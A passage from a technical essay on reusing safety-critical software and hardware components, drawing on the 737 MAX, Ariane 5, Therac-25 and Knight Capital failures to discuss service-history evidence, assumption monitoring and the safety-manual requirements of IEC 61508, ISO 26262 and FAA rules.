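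The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a different argument to regulators, that MCAS was an addition to Speed Trim, an older 737 system that also moves the stabilizer. Boeing employees settled on this description in 2013 because, according to their minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee that its staff had nevertheless expressly described MCAS to regulators as new.

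So the tanker's main effect seems to have been inside Boeing, where it made MCAS look familiar. That may have been worse than an open argument from the tanker's record, which the FAA could have answered by asking for the record and comparing the two designs. They differed in almost everything that mattered:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
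| Stabilizer movement | Once per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| How pilots disabled it | Pulled back on the control column | Followed the runaway stabilizer procedure |

Even a perfect record on the tanker would have been little evidence of how the MAX would behave with one faulty sensor, because the tanker's second sensor and simple override helped produce that record. The Therac-20's protective circuits contributed to its record in the same way.

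The similarity also affected Boeing's safety analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had analysed combinations of failures for a version of the software that, like the tanker's, contained only high-speed values. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise the analysis when it extended MCAS to low speeds, and the reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of any later version. The review concluded that the differences from the tanker were important enough that Boeing should have highlighted MCAS to the FAA as new.

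### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

If the old record doesn't transfer, an integrator could test the component in its new setting. This works well for modest reliability targets, but under the 3/*n* rule, the most critical equipment would need a very large number of failure-free demands or hours.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that the airliner target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours was reasonable. They calculated that it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

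They then considered how much a clean test can prove to someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, an engineer has to observe a billion first, which is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate that many.

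An engineer who already has good reasons to trust the software needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one example, the software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and there is time to test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe that the software meets the requirement before the test begins.

Past success with similar products might supply that belief. If a development method has met its target in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will do so again is

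(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next product an 11/12 chance of success, so there is about an 8% chance that it falls short. The rule also assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure similarity for software.

Engineers in other fields can often test a structure under a heavier load than it will meet in service and then trust it with a lighter one. For example, a bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 30. With software, success on one input doesn't guarantee success on a slightly different one. Ariane's navigation unit could convert a horizontal bias of 32,767 but shut down at 32,768. Software faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused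 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Under a different pattern of use, some of those faults might cause errors every week.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier message and thought it still held, though some details had changed. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation, but it can be doubtful whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a wrong answer. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as the one failure in 10,000 demands often attributed to them. The dependability that anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence available.

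Some engineers, such as Leveson in her later work on the Therac-25, preferred to leave probabilities out altogether. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. That seems right, though a number nobody can justify, like those in the Therac-25's fault tree, is worse than none. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini had suggested designing the larger system so that it does not need near-perfect software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry took this approach at the time. Under them, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms.

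### How standards treat service history

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Existing software can qualify for a safety function by one of three routes. Route 2s is for components that are *proven in use*, meaning that their record in earlier service shows they are fit for the purpose. It turns the condition of an unchanged profile into a rule by requiring the integrator to document that the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough, and to analyse any differences.

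Route 2s sent software engineers to a part of the standard that covers whole systems, including hardware, but excludes software. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC TS 61508-3-1, 2016), a technical specification, sets out software requirements and is meant to replace the old text. It allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. The component must have an available description that meets the standard's rules for software requirements and covers its previous use, and the data about its history must meet further conditions.

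The specification also warns that software that has worked satisfactorily may later behave differently, because hidden internal states can change how it responds to identical inputs. It says a proven-in-use claim could be difficult to make when the inputs include analogue data or a clock signal. Both warnings apply to the Patriot, whose hidden state was the time since its last restart.

The 3/*n* rule suggests why stopping at SIL 2 is sensible. For a function that works continuously, IEC 61508 requires a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours at SIL 2, and below one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Under the rule, supporting those rates would take about 3 million and 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A company with 350 units running day and night could collect 3 million hours in a year, but would need about a century to collect 300 million. *Software Reliability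 and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard still highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, although a later part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### When service history is good evidence

A record of failures transfers to a new use more easily than a clean record does. The blown fuses on the Chicago Therac-20 were evidence of a fault that could matter on any machine with the same code, however that machine was used.

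A clean record can transfer too if the integrator knows how far the profile has changed. Suppose that no class of input is more than *k* times as common in the new use as in the old, and that the component behaves the same way within each class. Each term in the sum for *p* can then grow by a factor of *k* at most, so

*p* in the new use ≤ *k* × *p* in the old use ≤ 3*k*/*n*

If *k* is 2, a record of 100,000 clean demands supports a bound of 6 in 100,000, which may be good enough. In the invented example, *k* is 10,000 and the bound rises to 30%, which is useless. If an input never occurred in the old use, *k* is not finite and the record supports no bound. To calculate *k*, someone must have recorded which inputs the component encountered, as well as whether it failed.

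Often the integrator has only a general belief that the new use is no harder than the old. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out how much evidence the old record provides in that case. They object to the habit of either reusing a record in full or discarding it. In their example, a driverless car has driven through winter in a city and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

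On the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's beliefs, confidence in this claim is 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and more winter driving beyond that would add little. Another 120 summer scenarios would achieve roughly the same increase, so a winter scenario is worth about an eighth of a summer one, even though the assessor expects summer to be easier.

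The figures are only illustrative, and the 90% is the weakest of them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, from 14% to 9%. But an assessor can count only the scenarios already known to be adverse. The dangerous input in the invented example would not have been among them, and it could become more common even as rain became less frequent.

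Evidence from the new use doesn't have this problem, and an integrator can collect it gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method from Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys driverless cars in stages and uses their safe operation so far to decide how much more to risk. In the invented example, with one failure in a hundred demands, a trial of 300 demands would probably have exposed the fault. About three of those demands would have gone wrong, so the trial would also have needed an interlock or a person able to stop the component from doing harm.

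## How assumptions are lost, and methods for finding and monitoring them

Before an assumption of use can prevent an accident, people have to take five steps:

1. Notice it.
2. Write it down.
3. Pass it to whoever needs it, usually the integrator.
4. Test whether it is true in the new setting.
5. Watch whether it stays true after deployment.

The three main accidents went wrong at different steps.

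| Accident | Assumption | Main step that failed | Another step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal bias fits in 16 bits | Writing down: the unit's specification did not state the limit | Testing: nobody ran the real unit through the new trajectory |
| Therac-25 | Separate hardware stops a wrong beam | Noticing: apparently nobody saw that the old software depended on it | Watching: the early overdoses did not lead AECL to the software |
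| 737 MAX | Pilots respond within about 4 seconds | Testing: the simulator sessions left out the other alarms | Passing on: the FAA did not learn of the 10-second reaction |

Noticing, writing down and passing on form a chain, because nobody can write down an assumption that no one has noticed. Testing and watching can work without the others. A ground test with the real navigation unit would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5 even if nobody had ever thought about horizontal bias. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances that people notice, record and pass on a false assumption, and *t* and *w* are the chances that testing and watching reveal it in time, then

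P(nobody catches it) = (1 − *abc*) × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a*, *b* and *c* are each 90%. More than a quarter of false assumptions then never reach the integrator. If testing catches half of those and monitoring catches half of the rest, about 7% of all false assumptions get through. A calculation like this probably underestimates the real share, because a team that hasn't noticed an assumption is also less likely to design a test that would break it.

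### Knight Capital

An assumption can pass every check before deployment and become false years later. This happened at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

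Knight's order router took customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. One of its features, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a configuration flag could still turn it on. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when a parent order was full, and did not retest it. The fault did no harm for years because the flag stayed off.

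In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. Knight reused the old flag to activate the new code and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short. These positions cost it more than $460 million.

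Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, presumably because they thought the old version was safe. But orders were still arriving with the flag on, and these now activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the failure, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

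### From hidden assumptions to warning signs

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how programs change over their lifetimes, thought this kind of decay was unavoidable. In *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution*, Lehman (2005) argued that the assumptions built into software gradually become false, whether or not anyone has stated them, and that this is probably the main reason software has to change. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) lists a "software uncertainty principle" alongside eight laws of software evolution. A program is finite but its surroundings have endless details, so programmers leave nearly all of them out. Leaving out a detail amounts to assuming it doesn't matter, and hardly anyone records these assumptions.

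TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that most airliners carry, contains a good example. It detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. Its designers assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. Within 5 nautical miles of an aircraft, that comes to

π × 5² × 0.3 ≈ 24 aircraft

They thought traffic might reach this level by 1990 and would not exceed it over the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on the figure. Lehman's argument implies that the figure will go out of date even if nobody changes the software, so someone should plan to review it. But his argument doesn't show which of a program's many assumptions to review first.

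RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for choosing which assumptions to monitor. It did so for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. One Army plan assumed that American forces would fight alongside allies. This assumption was not important in RAND's sense, because the plan would have stayed the same if they fought alone. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan would have failed if they were not.

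Planners then prepare three things for each assumption that is both important and vulnerable. A *signpost* is an event or threshold that indicates the assumption is weakening. A *shaping action* helps to keep the assumption true, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. The traffic limit in TCAS is important because the designers would have to redo their calculations if traffic exceeded it, and vulnerable because air traffic grows. A proposal to let aircraft fly closer together would be a signpost. Limiting the number of aircraft near a busy airport would be a shaping action, and working out settings for denser traffic in advance would be a hedging action.

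RAND's team found 23 assumptions behind the Army plan, eight of which the planners had left unstated. Of the nine that the team published as examples, only the unstated ones arguably met its own test of importance. People also forget assumptions they once stated. In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar of the RAND team warns that after a plan succeeds, its assumptions can become part of an organisation's routines until nobody is allowed to question them. Something similar happened to the alignment requirement on Ariane.

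There is little evidence that the method works, because surprises that didn't happen are hard to count. In late 2000 Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. *Assumptions Management in Software Development* (Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage, 2004) gives a simpler version of the approach for software, which is to identify assumptions, monitor them and act to limit the damage when they fail.

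Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, adapted RAND's ideas to safety engineering. Her *leading indicators* are warning signs that a safety-related assumption has failed or is close to failing. Engineers find the assumptions by working out how the system could reach each hazard and what is supposed to prevent it. Each indicator must name the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it is false. An indicator for the traffic limit might look like this:

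- **Assumption:** there are never more than 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles.
- **How to check it:** look up the highest count in radar records from the busiest airports.
- **When:** once a year, and before any change to the rules on spacing aircraft.
- **Action:** if the count passes 20, recalculate the device's settings.

Compared with a signpost, this adds a date, a procedure and a decision made in advance. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant in which engineers used a related method and found 43 warning signs. The plant was already using only six of them. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial shows that the method finds signs that experienced staff consider useful, but not that it prevents accidents. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to the underlying hazard analysis, has a chapter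 on leading indicators.

Software can make some of these checks itself while the system runs. A TCAS unit could count the aircraft around it and record a warning whenever there were more than 24. Knight's router could have checked, for every parent order, that

shares traded through child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not send this information to the router. A check that runs during operation covers every use instead of a yearly sample, but engineers have to choose its response carefully. On Ariane 5, the navigation units detected the overflow and responded by shutting down.

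Many assumptions concern things that no sensor measures. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The designers of TCAS had assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow it in that situation. According to Leveson, the airline involved had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking. The airline's training records would have revealed this, but onboard software could not have detected it.

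### Are there too many assumptions to watch?

All these methods face the objection that a complex system depends on countless assumptions, and that the one that mattered is obvious only after the accident. RAND's team conceded that 2,000 assumptions would clearly be too many to work with, and that planners can't know when they have found them all. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on its shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the loss.

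Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters are foreseeable, since people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act. This is partly true of the 737 MAX, since a Boeing engineer had asked about the failure of a single sensor. But after an accident, investigators know which old warning to look for. To judge how useful such warnings are, they would also have to count the equally worrying ones that no accident followed.

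Leveson proposes ranking assumptions by how severe the consequences would be if they failed, rather than by estimated probabilities, which can be badly wrong. Boeing's 787 had two battery failures in its first 52,000 flight hours, although the expected rate was one in 10 million hours, nearly 400 times lower. On likelihood, she asks only whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime. She admits that this still takes some judgement, because almost anything is possible and she is willing to disregard a meteorite hitting an aircraft. But her approach can keep the work manageable. An analysis of NASA's new safety organisation after the Columbia accident listed 250 risks, and most did not need continual monitoring because NASA could prevent them or prepare for them.

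Ranking covers only the assumptions that someone has noticed, and an assumption's rank can depend on that same assumption being true. For example, Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS was based on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly.

Tests that vary the environment can expose an assumption that nobody has noticed. At Knight, the flag could be on or off and a server could have the old or the new code. Of these four combinations, only the old code with the flag on was dangerous, and testing all four would have found it. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 conditions with two values each have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of values with as few as eight well-chosen tests, though a fault that needs three conditions at once may go undetected. They also have to think of the conditions to vary, which for Boeing would have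 included the alarms.

An independent barrier, like the Therac-20's interlocks, protects against unnoticed assumptions as well as unnoticed faults. Knight had reason to build one after October 2011, when it mistakenly used data from a disaster drill to generate price quotes, which cost it nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether it could block erroneous orders from any source.

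An automatic cap on the firm's exposure would not have required anyone to know about flags or old code. Knight set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but did not connect it to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a monitoring tool that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

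Even a barrier works only if someone knows which outcome to prevent and has a safe way to prevent it. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, as a broker can stop trading. The objection is therefore right that some assumptions will escape every method, but that is a weak reason not to look for them. Ariane's designers had narrowed the danger to three unprotected variables, AECL knew which interlocks it was leaving out, and Boeing had written down four assumptions about pilots. In each case a short list would have been enough to start asking the right questions. These three accidents are well known partly because they have clear explanations, so others may be less clear-cut.

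### Cost and schedule pressure

People sometimes know that safety depends on a condition and let it lapse because maintaining it takes money or time. In 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history, a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic methyl isocyanate. Safety depended on keeping the chemical refrigerated, but the plant was losing money and the company had ordered cost cuts. Leveson writes that staff turned off the refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and a similar accident the year before had killed one person.

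Schedules can have the same effect. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in freezing weather in 1986, against the advice of its contractor's engineers. Rubber seals in the boosters had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and each safe return made the next approval easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known problem the normalization of deviance. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and engineers who had once needed to show that a flight was safe now had to prove that it was unsafe. Leveson adds that tests had disproved the assumption that the seals would fail independently years before the launch, but nobody had updated the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

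Barkett and colleagues also see commercial pressure in Boeing's decision to modify the existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The most direct evidence of that pressure is the minutes recording Boeing employees' discussion of how to describe MCAS. The evidence on Ariane 5 is weaker and comes mostly from one project manager's complaint. At Knight, the SEC had approved the stock exchange's programme only four weeks before it began, so the firm may well have been in a hurry. But the SEC faulted the firm's controls and procedures, and a second person could have checked eight servers quickly.

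Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers now face the same pressures, because they compete to release models and treat the absence of a catastrophe after earlier releases as evidence of safety. Their historical cases make this plausible, but they chose cases that were thoroughly documented and say that these cases do not show how often such pressure leads to an accident.

Leveson recommends deciding in advance how to respond if an assumption fails, because people are more tempted to explain a failure away once it has happened. She also recommends giving the monitoring to people who aren't responsible for the budget or the deadline. Organisations can also monitor the pressure itself. For NASA's new safety organisation, she suggested tracking how long safety reviews took, because engineers who wait too long for approval start to work around the reviews.

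## Safety manuals and other written conditions for reusing a component

Engineers reused Ariane 4's navigation unit on Ariane 5 without a statement of the limits on its use. The Lions Board wanted such statements to be mandatory for critical devices, and several industries have standard ways of writing them. In the notation used for the door lock, the maker writes down the component's assumptions, A, and guarantee, G, and the integrator shows that the new environment satisfies A.

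Neither a component's maker nor the integrator who builds it into a system knows enough to assess its safety alone. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from a British industry group, the maker knows how the component can fail but has no direct knowledge of the system, its surroundings or the resources for maintaining it, while the integrator knows those things but usually not the details of the component's design. Whether a failure is dangerous also depends on the system. A valve that sticks shut may be safe on a fuel line and dangerous on a cooling line, so its maker can list the failure, but only the integrator can classify it as safe or dangerous.

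### The safety manual in IEC 61508

In IEC 61508, a *compliant item* is a component whose maker claims that it meets the standard. Each one needs a *safety manual*, which gives integrators the safety information they need for the whole system to meet the standard. *Purchasers and integrators of safety components and products* (Myklebust and Stålhane, 2022) dates this requirement to the standard's 2010 edition and summarises the manual's contents. Annex D of part 2 covers hardware, and Annex D of part 3 covers software.

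| Subject | Hardware manual | Software manual |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hardware and software configuration | Configuration of the software, and the computer and build tools it needs |
| Functions and interfaces | Specification of what the component can do | Instructions for use and installation, interface constraints |
| Limits of use | Constraints on the application | Assumptions, constraints the integrator must implement, knowledge the integrator needs |
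| Failures | Failure modes and rates, number of faults the component can tolerate | Known faults, unmet requirements, the safe state |
| Diagnostics and tests | Failures that diagnostics detect, how often they run and how they fail; periodic tests and maintenance | No separate entry |
| Changes | No separate entry | Reason for the release, compatibility with earlier versions, change control |

The software list has no failure rates because software does not wear out. It mainly covers the specification, the interfaces and the assumptions the designers made because they could not foresee every use.

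The maker must also justify every claim in the manual. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a set of checklists for assessors, adds that an integrator can supply missing evidence, but that nobody may use software in a safety-related system without evidence to support its assessment. The maker must list in the manual the remaining risks it is passing on. If it has not considered cyber security, it must say so there. Otherwise, readers might assume there is no problem.

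The entry on periodic tests shows how much a safety claim can depend on the integrator. A *proof test* looks for faults that the component's own diagnostics miss. Suppose that a shut-off valve develops such a fault at a rate of λ per hour, and that staff test it every *T* hours. On average a fault arises halfway between two tests, so for small values the average probability that the valve is broken when the plant needs it is

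λ*T*/2

With an invented rate of one fault in a million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability that the valve fails when needed is about 0.0044. IEC 61508 requires this probability to be below 0.01 at SIL 2 for a function that acts only occasionally, so the valve qualifies. If the plant tests the same valve only every three years, the probability rises to 0.013 and the valve no longer qualifies.

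Safety manuals can be very specific. The OPC Foundation develops standards for communication between industrial machines, and its *Safety manual* lists nine items for equipment that uses the foundation's safety protocol. One covers devices that switch to safe substitute values and need an operator to acknowledge the switch. If this happens more than once a day at SIL 2 or SIL 3, or more than once a week at SIL 4, someone should check the installation for interference, heavy network traffic or poor transmission. The manual must warn users that skipping the check is potentially unsafe.

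This entry gives the user a number to watch and an action to take when it gets too high, much like Leveson's leading indicators. The Therac-25's operators, who were used to pressing "P" after harmless stops, had no such threshold.

### Safety elements out of context in ISO 26262

Suppliers of car parts often develop a component before they know which car it will go into. The car standard ISO 26262 calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. Typical examples are microcontrollers and general-purpose communication software, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronics industry association ZVEI.

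Suppose a supplier sells software that tells a steering lock whether the car is moving. (The lock comes from another example in ZVEI's guideline.) The process has five steps:

1. The supplier assumes a safety requirement: the software must never report a speed of zero while the car is moving, because the lock could then engage. It also assumes that the carmaker will need ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four safety levels.
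2. The supplier develops the software to that requirement. The software reports zero only if the incoming speed message passes a checksum and has the expected sequence number.
3. The supplier states its assumptions in a safety manual. The most important is that the incoming signal already meets ASIL D, because a checksum can detect a corrupted message but not a wrong measurement.
4. The carmaker compares the assumed requirement with the one it has worked out for its own car, and checks that the assumptions of use are true there.
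5. If something doesn't match, the carmaker either rejects the component or adds a safety measure, such as a second speed measurement. The supplier could also change the software, but would then have to redo the safety work that the change affects.

The carmaker remains responsible for any safety requirement that the component doesn't cover, and has to justify any departure from the manual.

A component built for many customers usually contains functions that a particular carmaker doesn't need. The supplier sees these as tested features, while the carmaker sees code that should never run. ISO 26262 accepts them if the carmaker can make sure they stay off. ZVEI suggests several ways to do this, such as having the compiler remove functions that nothing calls, or monitoring the order in which the program's steps run.

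The alternative is to delete the unneeded code, which ZVEI says is required in some fields, such as aviation. But deletion creates a special version for one customer, which can no longer benefit from the common version's use in other projects. Ariane 5's alignment software and Knight Capital's Power Peg show the risk of leaving unneeded code in place.

### Conditions in railway and aviation rules

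The European railway standard EN 50129 puts the conditions of use, which it calls *safety-related application conditions*, in the *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. An assessor examines the conditions as part of this argument and reports on the whole safety case. A hazard log accompanies the conditions, and the safety case also identifies hazards that the maker hands over to the integrator or operator.

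Myklebust and Stålhane warn that an assessor may accept a condition that is unworkable for the buyer, such as a severe limit on use or a very detailed procedure. A maker can also use a condition to avoid fixing a bad design. They advise buyers to look for instructions of the form "don't use function X after function Z if variable A is less than 6", which suggest that the maker found a fault late and dealt with it in the manual. The code may contain other faults as well.

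An assessor could reasonably have accepted a written instruction to restart the Patriot's computer every few hours as a remedy for its clock error. The battery's ability to track a missile would then have depended on every crew remembering to do this in wartime.

Aviation has a more detailed way of dividing the work. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular also known as AC 20-148, applies to software that several aircraft systems may share. The industry's software guidance, DO-178B, sets a list of objectives for software development and testing. For each objective, the component's developer has to state:

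- whether it claims full, partial or no credit for meeting the objective;
- what it assumes about the integrator's use of the component;
- which documents show that the component meets the objective;
- what work the integrator still has to do.

A developer might assume, for example, that the integrator will use the same compiler with the same options. An integrator that changes the compiler can't claim credit for the objectives that depend on that assumption. The FAA also denies full credit if the integrator has any work left to do, even if the developer has described that work clearly.

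If the first product that contains the component passes certification, the FAA issues an acceptance letter that later projects can use. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes an early example, a module that compresses speech in a Rockwell Collins aircraft radio. The radio was certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737 in October 2004, and the letter for the module followed in January. The module was tied to its hardware, so an integrator who moved it to different hardware would have to repeat some of the work.

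The letter does not approve the component for any other aircraft, and it lapses if anyone changes the software. Later users have to recheck the assumptions and review the component's service record.

The developer must also keep a list of everyone who buys or uses the component, and integrators must report problems to the developer and the certification authority. A list like this could have helped AECL connect the Therac-20's blown fuses with the Therac-25. The hospital would still have had to recognise the blown fuses as a software problem, but it would have had a channel for reporting them. The FAA's scheme protects only projects that choose to follow it.

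### An entry for Ariane 4's navigation unit

A safety manual for the navigation unit (SRI) would have needed an entry for horizontal bias (BH), the number that overflowed on flight 501. The table is a reconstruction made in hindsight.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Ariane 4 SRI, with hardware and software version numbers |
| Function | Alignment, which runs for 50 seconds after the unit enters flight mode |
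| Condition of use | BH stays between −32,768 and 32,767 for all 50 seconds |
| Equivalent for the integrator | The horizontal velocity at which BH reaches the limit |
| If the condition is false | The processor shuts down and can't usefully restart in flight; the unit sends a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer must not read as flight data; a standby unit with the same software fails too |
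| Margin | The highest BH on any Ariane 4 trajectory, as a share of the limit |
| Integrator's check | Calculate BH for every planned trajectory, then run the real unit on simulated sensor signals |
| Evidence | The trajectory analysis behind the margin |

The horizontal velocity matters because an integrator can look it up in the rocket's trajectory data, which doesn't include the internal variable BH.

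On Ariane 5 the units entered flight mode 3 seconds before H0, the command to ignite the main engine, so the alignment was due to run until 47 seconds after it. With *t* as the time in seconds from H0, the integrator had to show that

−32,768 ≤ BH(*t*) ≤ 32,767 for −3 ≤ *t* ≤ 47

The check fails, because BH passed the limit at *t* = 36.7.

Even a rough version of the check would have raised the alarm. If BH grows roughly in proportion to horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5, the unit is safe to reuse only if the highest BH on Ariane 4 was below

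32,767 / 5 ≈ 6,550

An engineer recording a threefold margin on Ariane 4 might well have called it large, but it would have been too small for Ariane 5.

The integrator could then have changed the component, by protecting the conversion, or changed how the rocket used it, by ending the alignment at lift-off, as ESA did after the accident. With that second change, the condition would have had to hold only while the rocket was standing still.

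With a written limit, the main contractor could have made the comparison itself, even though the supplier's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory.

The designers would still have had to write the entry. The last row, "Evidence", might have helped most. Apparently nobody had done the trajectory analysis, so anyone filling in the form honestly would have had to leave that row blank. This would have exposed the missing analysis while the unit was still flying on Ariane 4.

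The FAA's circular contains a safeguard that doesn't depend on the entry. Because a reusable component will go into different systems, it must handle out-of-range data, and both its developer and its integrators must test that it does. A test that pushed BH past its limit would have shut down the unit during bench testing.

### Weaknesses in practice

Buyers often look at a certificate instead of the safety manual. IEC 61508 requires the manual but not a certificate, so a component with only a certificate doesn't comply with the standard. Anyone can issue a certificate, and it may cover only a few clauses of the standard. The 61508 Association calls certification "neither sufficient nor necessary" to show that a component is free enough of design faults.

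The figures on a certificate may also describe the best case. Some products, such as safety controllers, come in many configurations and may reach their advertised safety level in one but no safety level in another.

Even an accurate figure for a component does not settle the matter, because a SIL applies to a whole safety function. Suppose that the valve with a failure probability of 0.0044 works with a sensor at 0.004 and a controller at 0.002. Each is comfortably within the SIL 2 limit of 0.01, but the function fails if any of them does, so its probability of failure is about

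0.0044 + 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.0104

which is just outside it. Nor can engineers trust the last digits of a sum like this. The Association points out that they can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of about ten, so it considers figures with two or three decimal places inappropriate or even misleading. It wants manuals to give a range, preferably based on the worst conditions that the maker allows.

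Certifiers and manufacturers can also misunderstand each other. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment of functional safety. According to the Association, a certifier sometimes thinks it has sold a simple certificate while the manufacturer thinks it has bought that assessment. Each may then believe that the other has dealt with the requirement.

Integrators also fail to meet conditions that the manual states clearly. ZVEI warns that a company considering a ready-made component can easily overlook the work its manual will require, such as extra tests during integration. Neither ZVEI nor the Association gives figures for how often this happens, so the warnings rest on their members' experience. They are plausible, partly because the manuals are long. Myklebust and Stålhane found that the few safety manuals they examined were between 100 and 200 pages long, and that integrators often also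 needed some of the documents cited in them.

A longer manual can therefore be less safe. Suppose that a manual has 50 conditions and that an integrator has a 98% chance of carrying out each one, independently of the others. The chance that it carries out all 50 is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

A maker has little reason to shorten the list of conditions, since each extra one moves some responsibility to the integrator. The Lions Board thought that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption about BH from reviewers, and a long manual might have hidden it too. Ranking conditions by the severity of the consequences of violating them, as Leveson suggests for assumptions, would help readers find the few whose violation could destroy the rocket.

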